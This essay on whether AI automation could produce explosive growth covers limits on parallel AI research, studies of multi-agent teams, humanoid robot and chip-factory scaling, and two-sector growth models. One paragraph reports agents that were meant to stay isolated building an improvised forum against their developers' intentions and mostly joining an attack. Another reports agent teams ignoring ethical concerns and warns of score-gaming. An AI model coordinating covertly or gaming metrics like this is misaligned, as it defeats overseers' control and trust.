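Growth models account for duplicated work with λ, the exponent on research labour in the equation for software progress. If λ is 0.5, 100 times as many researchers make discoveries only 10 times as fast, because 100^0.5 is 10. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses λ to adjust for duplicated research.

The 0.5 is only an illustration. The historical average of 1.40 that Chan and colleagues use may be right for a growing field with thousands of people, but it is hard to believe for 20 million agents working on the same problem. A lower λ would also reduce the returns to research, so it affects whether progress accelerates at all.

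Going from 2,000 researchers to 20 million would speed up discovery 100-fold if λ were 0.5 and 10,000-fold if it were 1. Under Amdahl's law, the speed-up would be at most 20-fold if 5% of the work must be done in sequence. The growth equation has no such limit, so enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the equation stops holding at this extreme, because some problems have to be solved in order and hardware speed is limited.

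### Trammell's ceiling

In July 2026, Epoch AI's head of economics, Trammell (2026), addressed the missing ceiling in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He argues that twice the labour, machines and land can always produce at least twice as many goods, because people can do the same thing twice. But if two research teams do the same work, the second copy of their discovery is worth almost nothing. More researchers therefore help only if they can divide the research into different useful tasks, work on them at the same time and combine the results.

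Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double its productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many ideas at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelisation technology, and the software that coordinates teams of agents is another example. The useful research effort is whichever of two quantities is scarcer:

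useful effort = min(research inputs, inputs that parallelisation technology can put to use)

If only 100,000 AI researchers can do useful work with the available tools, adding another 19.9 million won't speed up research until the tools improve. Improving the tools is also a research problem, with the same limits on how many researchers can work on it at once.

Trammell thinks that parallelisation technology has usually kept up in the past, and that progress was limited mostly by a lack of researchers. If so, historical data would hardly show the ceiling. After automation, the number of AI researchers could grow much faster than anyone's ability to organise them. He distinguishes three cases:

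- If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as research inputs, the standard models are right and the ceiling makes no difference.
- If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but the rate does not keep rising.

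The worked example by Chan and colleagues, in which progress becomes ten times as fast within 17 months, shows roughly how sensitive the result could be. Suppose the ceiling limits research from the start and rises by a fixed percentage with each doubling of algorithmic efficiency.

| Rise in the ceiling with each doubling of efficiency | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
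|---|---|---|
| 100% | 76% | 17 months |
| 74% | 93% | About four and a half years |
| 65% | 100% | Never |

If the ceiling rises by 74% instead of 100%, the wait more than triples. If it rises by only 65%, the acceleration disappears, even though the returns to research are still well above 1. So an estimate of r is not enough to predict an explosion. Trammell says it can still rule one out, because if algorithms have improved more slowly than research inputs, his model doesn't produce an explosion either.

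Trammell argues that even with many more chips, researchers could not run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. Even if each parameter were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions, too many to store in a structure vastly larger than the observable universe. More realistic research is limited in two ways. First, experiments have serial depth, which means some computations need the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments side by side, but only better technology, such as faster chips, makes each one finish sooner. Second, the researchers have to coordinate by choosing different plans, learning from one another's results and fitting the results together.

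The ceiling applies to the number of researchers rather than their quality. If it limited progress, a company could use its computing power to run fewer but more capable agents. Trammell expects that AI systems could improve their research judgement much faster than people do. Even a fixed ceiling might allow a large one-time jump if it were far above the number of researchers that companies employ today, but nobody knows how high it is.

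### Do AI agents coordinate better than people?

Trammell gives several reasons why AI agents might divide research more effectively than human researchers do. A new agent can start with the same weights and information as the others, whereas a new employee needs years of education. Agents can share code, experiment logs and other results in a form that each can use directly. They will presumably not leave to found a competitor, as human researchers often do.

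But agents that start out the same tend to think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers could eventually make AI teams more diverse than human teams, though AI teams are much less diverse today.

Better organisation can already help AI agents solve more problems. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 very hard mathematics problems. Independent agents solved 35% of them (8 problems), a team of four solved 57%, and an organisation that worked in phases solved 78% (18 problems). The phased organisation explored alternatives and had a team check each promising answer, while the system without this structure settled into one line of reasoning. The sample is small, but the difference is large, and it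 came from managing the agents differently rather than from using a better model.

Agents can also organise themselves, sometimes against their developers' intentions. In the security incident that Chan and colleagues describe, OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised forum, according to Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026). Once agents on the forum had found a way to carry out the attack, more than 90% of the 533 active agents joined in.

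Infobae also describes a less favourable study from Emory and Stanford universities, which found that teams of agents did worse than their most capable member, even when they knew who it was. They tended to average the expert's opinion with everyone else's, and larger teams did this more. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* covers a test in which 50 agents had three hours to build a civilisation in Minecraft. Four of them spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal. This is only an anecdote, but the researchers said it resembled what they had seen among coding agents.

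A team may also neglect the purpose of its work. In a study by Anthropic and the research programme MATS, teams did better than single agents on the commercial goal of all 12 simulated tasks, but worse on ethics. Agents with narrow roles, such as preparing financial projections, concentrated on their own part, and agents that ignored ethics also ignored emails from agents that raised ethical concerns. The ethical gap was much smaller with a newer model, so it does not seem inevitable. But an AI research team could make a similar mistake by improving a score while nobody checks whether it still measures anything useful.

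### One agent or many, for the same computation

Teams of agents often look better than single agents simply because they use more computation. In 2025, Anthropic's research system, in which a lead agent sends out sub-agents to search for information, beat a single agent by 90.2%. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* reports that the number of tokens used explained about 80% of the differences in performance in Anthropic's tests.

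*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, giving single agents and teams the same instructions, tools and computing budget. On financial analysis, which divides easily, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On planning tasks in a game, where each step depends on the last, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. Splitting a fixed budget left each agent with fewer tokens for reasoning, and coordination used up some of those.

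When agents worked independently and the system only collected their results, errors multiplied 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked the work first. Extra agents tended to lower performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. The published version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, treats this threshold as a practical rule rather than a law. The rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of validation cases on two software benchmarks.

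As models improve, single agents will score above 45% on more tasks, so teams will be worth using on fewer tasks. But a single agent mostly fails at many of the problems that matter most for AI research.

Teams can do much better on such problems. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that shared a folder of notes with agents that worked separately. On ARC-AGI-3, a test that requires solving unfamiliar problems, a team of any given size matched about four times as many separate agents, and the advantage grew with the size of the team. Communication can therefore offset some of the steep diminishing returns of separate attempts, but the result does not show that it removes the parallelisation penalty.

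In another of their tests, agents tried to shrink a program that recognises handwritten digits. Four communicating agents got it down to 1,957 bytes, while the best single agent reached 3,160 and the best known human solution was 2,461. But Park and colleagues found that independent agents may do better when computation is scarce or when there is no clear measure of progress.

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) models the choice between one agent and many. Agents vote on a yes-or-no question, and each agent's edge over a coin toss grows as a power of the computation it receives. If the agents err independently and each has only a small edge, 100 votes are about ten times as informative as one. Suppose we split one agent's budget among 100. If the power is 0.3, each agent keeps a quarter of the original edge, and voting more than makes up for the loss. If the power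 is 0.7, each keeps only 4%, and the single agent is more accurate. Copies of the same model often make the same mistakes, which makes voting less useful.

The benefit also depends on which part of the work a company divides. @IT's *GPT、Claude、Gemini「理想の上司」は？* describes how the AI company Cohere had agents rebuild 200 programs that they could run but whose code they could not read. A single agent passed 52.1% of the hidden tests on average, and a team passed 61.8%. But telling the single agent to plan, implement and verify raised its score to 57.7%, more than halfway to the team's result. With the same instructions, the team reached 63.1%. Teams cost four to seven times as much as a single agent.

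Using helpers only for investigation and planning gave almost the same score as using them at every stage, for about half the cost. Cohere then tried a cheaper model for the planning helpers. Increasing their number from 2 to 16 raised the score from 59.6% to 61.8%. Each helper ran the original program about seven times regardless of team size, so adding helpers gave the lead agent more information about how the program behaved. Using more than four helpers for coding slightly lowered the score, because each received a smaller part of the plan.

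The main reason to use a large team is to finish sooner, and comparisons at equal computation don't measure that. A model writes one token after another, which limits how much computation a single agent can use in an hour. The 1,000 agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem wrote about two billion tokens. At 100 tokens a second, one agent would have needed almost eight months just to write that many. A company in a hurry might therefore choose a team even if the team wasted most of its computation.

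### Why proofs divide more easily than research

Most of the largest successes are in mathematics, where agents can agree on the exact statement of a lemma before anyone has proved it. One agent can then try to prove the lemma while others use it in their own proofs. The September team used Prove2Me, a platform that kept a graph linking each statement to the smaller ones it depended on. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory whose members helped build the platform, counts 29,500 intermediate theorems in the finished proof. Anthropic says that Prove2Me stored statements and proofs in separate files, which sped up checking. Before the team adopted Prove2Me, Claude's early attempts failed because agents lost track of the state of the project.

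Lean also means that agents don't have to trust one another. It checks each proof and rejects faulty ones, so a mistake in one of thousands of pieces can't go unnoticed and spoil the rest. Agents still have to state the problem correctly. The website Left to Solve, where volunteers' agents work on open mathematical problems, reported 2,616 solutions within days of its launch in November 2026. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* notes that some are valid proofs of wrongly stated questions. The site's problems are also independent, so hundreds of agents can work on them with hardly any coordination.

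The Fermat team also had the advantage that Wiles had already found the proof, so the agents could see from his argument which large pieces they needed and how the pieces fitted together. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, a mathematician with a five-year grant for the same job says we learn a great deal about formalisation from the result, but nothing about mathematics.

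Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had found a solution to an unsolved problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, in 88 hours, with a computer-checked proof. If all the agents ran the whole time, their combined running time was about 100 years. A single agent might have needed less, since many of the 10,000 may have duplicated one another's work or followed dead ends. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The dispute matters here because choosing a method is much harder to divide among agents than carrying it out.

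Open-ended research lacks most of these advantages. The result of one experiment often determines which experiment is worth running next, so nobody can list all the tasks in advance. Results are noisy, and two improvements that each work alone may not work together. In an early Anthropic prototype, Claude agents without a leader picked the next most obvious problem. The engineer who built it put most of the effort into the agents' working environment, because running them in a loop was useful only if they could tell how to make progress.

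Software lies in between, because tests can catch many mistakes but can't fully define a good product. More than 1,000 agents built a working prototype of an operating system in eight days, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes a web browser that a large team of agents built from scratch for the coding company Cursor. The browser worked as a proof of concept but was far from polished.

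The best example from AI research is the supervision problem on which Anthropic's agents closed 97% of the gap. Live in the Future attributes the 800 hours of work to nine agents running for about 89 hours each. If they ran at the same time, the project took less than four days. But the agents had a numerical score to improve, and their result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. Anthropic also did not compare them with a single agent working for 800 hours, so we can't tell from this result how much they gained by dividing the work.

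Trammell proposes an experiment to measure how much faster research goes when more agents share it. Researchers could give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and compare their progress over a fixed period. This would show how many agents can work on the problem before extra ones mostly duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number. Because every group would start from the same point, the experiment would separate the limits of teamwork from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The result would probably be too optimistic for research on the largest models, because NanoGPT trains quickly and gives a clear score.

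## Could robots build the chip factories, and more robots?

Teams of AI agents can write software and design chips, but people still build the chip factories, power plants and mines that chip supply depends on. Once AI developers have outbid other buyers for existing production, the number of chips can grow only as fast as people build and run new factories and supply them with electricity and materials. If robots could do this work and also build more robots, the size of the human workforce would no longer limit how fast chip production grows.

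### What people still do in a fab

Machines already do nearly all the work on the wafers in a modern chip factory. Sealed pods carry the wafers along rails under the ceiling, software routes the pods, and robot arms load the wafers into the processing machines. People rarely touch a wafer, partly because dust from their skin and clothes would ruin it.

Most of the manual work in an operating fab is maintenance. Technicians clean the machines, replace worn parts and try to find out why a machine has started to produce faulty chips. Building a fab takes even more manual work. Construction workers lay the foundations, assemble the clean rooms and fit the pipes for gases and very pure water. Specialists from the suppliers then install and calibrate each machine. Skilled technicians also assemble the machines themselves, including ASML's lithography systems.

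More robots on the production line would add little to the supply of chips. To increase it, robots would have to take over repairs, construction and the manufacture of chip-making equipment. These jobs are harder to automate than moving wafers, because they vary from day to day and a mistake can stop very expensive production.

### Robots in late 2026

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, counts factory robots, which are programmable machines, mostly arms, that weld, lift and assemble. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that their number grew by 9% in 2025, a rate that would double it in eight years. Annual installations rose 11% that year to more than 600,000, with 59% of them in China. The IFR forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029, which would mean steady but slightly slower growth. According to IFR's *New World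 Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal*, the world average is 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, or one for every 66 employees.

Most of these robots repeat a programmed motion. Humanoid robots are meant to do many different jobs in places designed for people, and their production is growing much faster, although counts vary. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives a world total of more than 22,000, while TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body put China's shipments alone at more than 40,000. The sources probably define humanoids differently. The IFR's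 definition, for example, doesn't require legs.

On TechNode's figures, shipments nearly quadrupled in a year, so they doubled about every six months. But this growth started from almost nothing, and it depended on human workers and existing suppliers. Early doublings are also easy to misread. *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Chinese company PrimeBOT doubled its total output from 5,000 to 10,000 robots in two weeks. At that rate of production, the next doubling would take four weeks and the one after that eight.

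Few humanoids do useful factory work so far. About 7,000 were sold for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, and many buyers wanted them for research or to collect training data. Carmakers were running pilots with a few robots, or at most a few dozen, in each plant. Manufacturing accounted for 13% of the humanoids Counterpoint counted in the first half of 2026, or roughly 3,000 robots. Factories install about a hundred times as many conventional robots in six months. Counterpoint's total for the year had passed 38,000 by the end of September, but Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that industrial use was still mainly experimental.

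American manufacturers have shipped far fewer humanoids. Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Tesla reported in October 2026 that it had started producing its Optimus robot in Fremont, California, where it had stopped making two car models to free up space. Elon Musk wants to make 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, or about a million a year, according to La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica*. He warned that growth would be slow at first and that reliability was still a major obstacle. Tesla is keeping this year's robots in-house for testing and data collection.

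The best evidence of regular factory work comes from a BMW plant in South Carolina, where Figure's robots worked for eleven months and took part in more than 30,000 vehicle production cycles. This was a reasonable test of endurance on a repetitive job, but it is much weaker evidence of whether such a robot could repair a lithography machine. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* notes that both Tesla and Figure plan production lines on which robots help build robots.

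### From AI-directed workers to very small machines

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, argue that physical production could accelerate if robots became good enough to build more and better robot factories. They expect this industrial explosion to start after AI has automated most cognitive work, and to be slower than an intelligence explosion. Developers can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as they have trained it, whereas building millions of robots would take years even with a perfect design.

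In the first of Davidson and Hadshar's three stages, AI directs human workers. Workers could wear cameras and microphones, and the AI could advise each of them in real time, improve the routines of whole factories and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. The best manual workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average one, so better instructions might double output per worker. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, so better management might triple output again. The manual workforce might also double as people lost office jobs to AI. Multiplying these gains gives a factor of twelve, which the researchers round to ten.

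This estimate is probably too high. A firm may be more productive because it has better workers, in which case the calculation counts the same advantage twice, or because it has newer machines, which advice can't supply. Extra workers also need machines and materials. Fabs already run day and night, so adding former office workers would hardly increase their output, though these workers could help build new fabs.

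The second stage begins when robots can do all the physical work, including making more robots. A network of factories, rather than any single robot, would copy itself by producing the parts, the machines that make the parts, and the machines that make those machines. Humanoid robots would be useful at first, because most equipment is designed for human hands, but Davidson and Hadshar expect specialised machines to replace many of them. They estimate that the network could copy itself about once a year using today's physical technology.

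In the third stage, which is by far the most speculative, very small machines would do the building. Small things can reproduce faster, partly because they have more surface for their size and can take in material more quickly. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double their population in days. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of duckweed, a floating plant that can double its mass in under 48 hours. These examples show that physics allows fast copying. But these organisms can't build chip factories, and Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that such simple replicators may be too limited to rebuild an industrial economy.

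### Where the one-year estimate comes from

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time in two ways. One compares what factories produce in a year with what they are worth. US manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all the value added each year were new factories and machines, the stock of buildings and equipment would double in about two years.

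Their calculation leaves out human labour, which makes up roughly half the cost of producing new equipment. On the other hand, automated factories could run at night, and better management by AI might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. After adjusting for these factors, they estimate a doubling time of a year or less.

The second method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked 24 hours a day, twice as productively as the average person, would do the work of six people, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months.

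But that price applies only if the manufacturer can use an existing factory. Rapid growth would require new factories, and the manufacturer would have to recover their cost from the robots within months instead of over about ten years. Building a factory in weeks would also be extremely expensive, if it were possible at all. These costs raise the estimate to between one and two years. Cheap AI engineers and managers might then halve the cost of a robot, bringing the estimate back to about a year.

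*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also starts from the return on investing in robots. It argues that the number of robots could well double within months, even if the earnings of existing robots paid for all the new ones. Outside investment could speed up this growth, at least until the market was saturated.

Neither method is precise. The first treats the output of a bakery as if it could be turned into machine tools, and the second depends on robots that can already do everything a person can. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note. Their main text gives a final estimate of about a year, but the appendix ends with "a few years".

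### Why later doublings could be shorter

If the technology stayed the same, each doubling of the stock of factories and robots would take equally long. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to become cheaper as manufacturers gain experience, which would shorten the doubling time. If a robot took half as many resources to make, the stock could double in half the time.

They have no good data on how quickly robot costs would fall as production grows, so they borrow figures from other industries. In the economy as a whole, production must double about three times before costs halve. Most industries in their table need between one and ten doublings, and they think one to five is likely for robots.

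Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one is 20% shorter, which is roughly what three doublings per halving of cost implies. The second doubling takes 9.6 months, the third 7.7 and the fourth 6.1. Ten doublings take

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁹ ≈ 4.5 years

and multiply the number of robots by 1,024. The table gives the time for other rates of learning.

| Doublings of production needed to halve the cost | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
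|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.0 years |
| 3 | 79% | 4.4 years |
| 5 | 87% | 5.8 years |
| Costs never fall | 100% | 10 years |

If the first doubling took two years instead of one, every figure in the last column would double. The starting number matters too. Manufacturers have shipped roughly 50,000 humanoids since the beginning of 2025, and ten doublings would turn these into about 50 million, far fewer than the billions of people who do physical work. In the 20% example, six more doublings would bring the total above three billion in less than five months.

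Those last doublings are hard to believe. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, which is exceptionally fast for a large plant. The fifth doubling in the example already takes only about 150 days, so construction would have to speed up too. Davidson and Hadshar extend the same reasoning to 100 trillion robots, the number that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power if each robot used as much energy as a human body. Their middle estimate for the doubling time at that point is a few hours, and their most aggressive estimate is less than a second. The most aggressive estimate mainly shows that learning curves can't continue over a billionfold increase in production.

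The curves could also mislead over shorter periods. They come from industries that grew over decades, while science and other technologies also advanced. If costs fell partly because of those advances, producing the same amount in five years would lower costs less.

### An estimate from input-output tables

Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar doubling time with more detailed data. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), an article for AI Frontiers, uses US government tables of what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium, for instance, includes the ore, electricity and machining needed to produce it. The tables cover 402 industries, and companion tables list their buildings and equipment. The latest complete set is from 2017.

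For example, a hypothetical machine factory worth $100 million can make its own buildings and equipment. It produces $100 million of goods a year, using $45 million of them as materials and $5 million to replace worn-out equipment. If the remaining $50 million goes into expansion, the factory grows by half each year and doubles in about 1.7 years.

With hundreds of industries, the same accounting becomes a set of equations:

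x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the output of every industry, and g is the growth rate. A gives the materials each industry uses per dollar of output, D the replacements for worn-out equipment, and K the buildings and equipment it needs. The calculation finds the mix of industries that maximizes g, using a method the mathematician John von Neumann worked out. The resulting economy makes mostly machinery, metals, energy and buildings, and very few consumer goods.

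Binder adds robots and computers to the tables to replace every worker. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, from his technical series, assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and does the job of about four people because it works almost all the time. It also assumes that replacing a worker's brain takes a petaflop of computing power (10¹⁵ operations a second) during working hours, so a server with eight GPUs can replace more than a hundred people. Allowing for costlier mining and a six-month delay for buildings, Binder calculates that the economy would double in 1.2 years at emergency levels of production, or in nine months if every plant ran every hour of the week.

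Today's economy grows more slowly than one staffed by robots would, mainly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it produces. Building more factories makes little sense when nobody can staff them. If robots could staff them, most of the output could go into further growth. Even if only half did, output would double about every 20 months.

The result doesn't depend much on the price of robots. If both robots and the computation for their brains cost ten times as much, doubling takes just over two years with factories running at today's hours. But the estimate for the brain spans four orders of magnitude, so a tenfold increase doesn't cover the full range. In the comments on Part 1, Binder concedes that a thousandfold increase could slow growth considerably, although he expects computing costs to fall quickly.

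The larger assumption is that AI can do every job. Binder argues that a system able to do all remote work would already have the planning, spatial reasoning and quick reactions needed to control a robot. His calculation includes no new technology beyond what full automation requires, which makes it cautious in one respect, because production methods would surely improve. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* points out that even without new inventions, automated companies could do without lunches, much of their office space and the cabs of their vehicles.

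The two estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker support than it would otherwise be. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting their first method, and both estimates use American government figures for the value of physical capital. Binder's estimate is better because it distinguishes industries that make machines from those that make consumer goods such as bread, but neither estimate tests whether robots can do the work.

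### Getting there from today's economy

An economy built for growth would double in about a year, but today's economy makes too few machine tools and too many consumer goods to grow that fast. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the transition, starting when AI and robots can replace every worker. It assumes that people keep consuming as much as they do now and that the remaining output goes to whatever speeds up growth.

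Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the economy now makes little of them compared with what fast growth would require. Energy takes longest, because it is already a large industry and power stations need a lot of equipment. The table shows how many years energy production takes to reach each multiple of its present level.

| Assumptions | Twice | Four times | Eight times |
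|---|---|---|---|
| Factories keep today's hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Emergency production | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Emergency production, half of output saved, half-year construction delay | 4.3 | 6.6 | None given |

In the last and most realistic case, the first doubling takes more than four years and the second just over two. Growth speeds up while the economy shifts towards making machines, then settles at a steady rate unless the technology improves.

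Robots are not the slowest part. Their number passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth under emergency production. According to the summary in Part 2, Denain and Rivière (2026) looked at comparable products, factory construction and supplies of parts in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* and found that manufacturers could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand suddenly surged. Even the lower figure is about a hundred times Counterpoint's forecast of just over 50,000 for 2026.

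Chip factories may be a much bigger problem than robots. A reader of Part 1 objected that doubling the production of leading chips every year could be tricky with current technology, and that even a massive increase in spending might not overcome the long lead times. Binder replied that chips account for a small share of the equipment the economy needs, and that manufacturers could make up for long delays by starting more factories at once. But he admitted that he might have missed a shortage hidden inside a larger sector.

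That could easily happen in tables that measure industries in dollars. An industry can be small in dollars and still be impossible to expand quickly if only one company makes an essential machine, as with the finest lithography. Older kinds of chips would be easier to produce in large numbers and would be good enough for many of a robot's parts. But an economy that doubled its steel and its robots every year could still be short of the chips that the best AI runs on.

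### Are the hands good enough?

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that better AI wouldn't solve robotics on its own. Language models learned from an enormous amount of text, but robots have no comparable record of how people use their hands. Companies can collect one by letting robots practise or by having people steer them, but both are slow and expensive. A robot may also break something when it fails, whereas a language model that fails at a maths problem only wastes some computation. Simulations help with planning and large movements, but less with fine control, where small errors in an object's simulated friction or softness matter a great deal.

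The hardware is limited too. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, while a hand from the robot maker Unitree has 94 touch sensors. An average man can lift at least 20 kilograms with each hand, while NASA's Robonaut 2 could lift nine and the Shadow hand, a well-known research model, four. Robonaut 2 flew to the International Space Station in 2011, so it's a poor guide to robots made in 2026, and the difference in touch is more serious. Electric motors also work less well at small sizes, which makes it difficult to build strong, quick fingers. Researchers are still developing artificial muscles and skins that might replace current parts.

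Binder thinks the main problem has been controlling robots. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through robots. Amputees have farmed and welded with a simple split hook that has no sense of touch. A reader of Inference Magazine argues that since people learn to steer an unfamiliar robot within hours, a superintelligent AI should manage at least as well without first collecting years of data.

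This is a good reply to the argument about data. It shows that fairly crude hands can do a lot under skilled control, and engineers can redesign a task so that it needs no fingers, such as by mounting a tool directly on the arm. But remote operation proves little about speed or cost, because a surgeon's robot works for a few hours under constant supervision, while a factory robot has to keep up with the line for years.

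Small failure rates matter more in a factory without human workers. If a robot does 2,000 operations in a shift and gets 99.9% of them right, it makes two mistakes. A person can fix both, but in a fully automated factory another machine has to recognise and fix them. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* says that humanoids must also match conventional automation in cycle time, energy use and maintenance costs. The evidence from factories in 2026 doesn't yet show that they can.

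### Parts, permits and time to learn

The supply chain for humanoid robots is still immature. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* finds that suppliers of many of the most important and expensive parts are only beginning to prepare for large-scale production. Musk has said that almost every part of Optimus is new and has no supply chain, according to Taralej's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*. High demand would attract suppliers, as it has for other products, but these suppliers would need their own factories and machine tools.

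Raw materials look like less of a problem, at least for the first few doublings. Most of the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and equipment would require about as much copper as people have ever mined. Part 1 estimates that the ore would then contain 0.37% copper instead of 0.5%. If the economy grew to ten times its present size, the ore would contain about 0.15%, close to the point where extraction becomes enormously more expensive. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses, though motors would be somewhat larger. Cheap oil would run out sooner, and replacing fossil fuels with solar or nuclear power at present costs would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

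Permits could cause longer delays than geology. Binder's six-month delay covers construction, but a mine or power station may wait years for permission to start. He expects rules to slow growth without stopping it, because places that allowed the robots would become much richer than those that didn't. This argument is plausible for ordinary factories, which companies can build almost anywhere, but less convincing for leading chip factories, because a handful of governments have authority over the few companies that make the necessary equipment.

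The deepest disagreement is about how much intelligence speeds up physical learning. An AI that learned ten times as much from each robot would gain the experience of about 3.3 extra doublings of production. In the 20% example, this would cut the first doubling from twelve months to less than six, and all ten doublings from 4.5 years to about two. But this gain would come only once, and each doubling would still be only 20% shorter than the last. For growth to accelerate faster, the AI would have to keep getting better at learning from each robot.

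It might manage this partly by replacing experiments with calculation. Modern engineers can design a bridge that stands on the first attempt, whereas earlier builders needed many failures. Materials and wear are harder to calculate. Inference Magazine gives the example of a touch sensor that must survive a month of heavy use. Engineers can test a thousand sensors at once and stress them more than a factory would, but some faults appear only with time. A company that doubled its robots every few months would build most of them before it knew how long the first ones lasted.

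## When do gains in several dimensions compound into explosive growth?

Algorithms, chips and robots all run into diminishing returns or long delays on their own. They could still accelerate together, because progress in one dimension can offset a slowdown in another. The economic model by Davidson and colleagues is the most complete attempt so far to calculate how much progress in each dimension would have to speed up the others for this to happen.

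Earlier models were much simpler. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues about their work, mentions one by Aghion and colleagues (2019), in which a machine's capability grows at a rate that depends on its present capability. A single number determines whether that growth dies down or explodes. In their newer model, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues replace this number with several, most of which economists can at least try to measure.

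### Two sectors that would each slow down alone

Suppose that a fixed number of researchers work on software and a fixed number on hardware. S is the efficiency of the software and H the quality of the hardware. Leaving out constant factors, their growth rates are

growth rate of S = H^p / S^b

growth rate of H = S^p / H^b

Each sector has its own b, which measures diminishing returns, as β does in the equation for software progress, and its own p, which measures the spillover from the other sector.

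Suppose b is 0.5 for software and 0.4 for hardware. Neither sector could then grow explosively alone. If hardware stopped improving, each doubling of software efficiency would take 41% longer than the last. If software stopped improving, each doubling of hardware would take 32% longer than the last.

Now let both improve, with a spillover of 0.5 in each direction. If software gets 1% better, hardware can advance by a further 1.25% before its growth falls back to the old rate, because 0.5/0.4 is 1.25. That in turn lets software advance by another 1.25%, because 0.5/0.5 is 1. The trip around the loop has turned 1% into 1.25%, and the next trip starts from there. Growth explodes if a trip returns more than went into it, which happens when

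b (software) × b (hardware) < p (to software) × p (to hardware)

In the example, 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 is less than 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The table shows results for other spillovers once the ratio of the two sectors' growth rates has become constant. The last column assumes that the first doubling of hardware takes a year.

| Spillover in each direction | Length of each hardware doubling compared with the last | Time until the equations reach infinity |
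|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 103% | Never |
| 0.5 | 97% | 29 years |
| 0.6 | 90% | 10 years |

With a spillover of 0.5, growth is explosive in the economists' sense, but for a long time hardly anyone would notice. Hardware would have to become a million times better (20 doublings) before its growth rate doubled. Small changes in the spillovers make a large difference, and nobody has measured spillovers to within 0.1.

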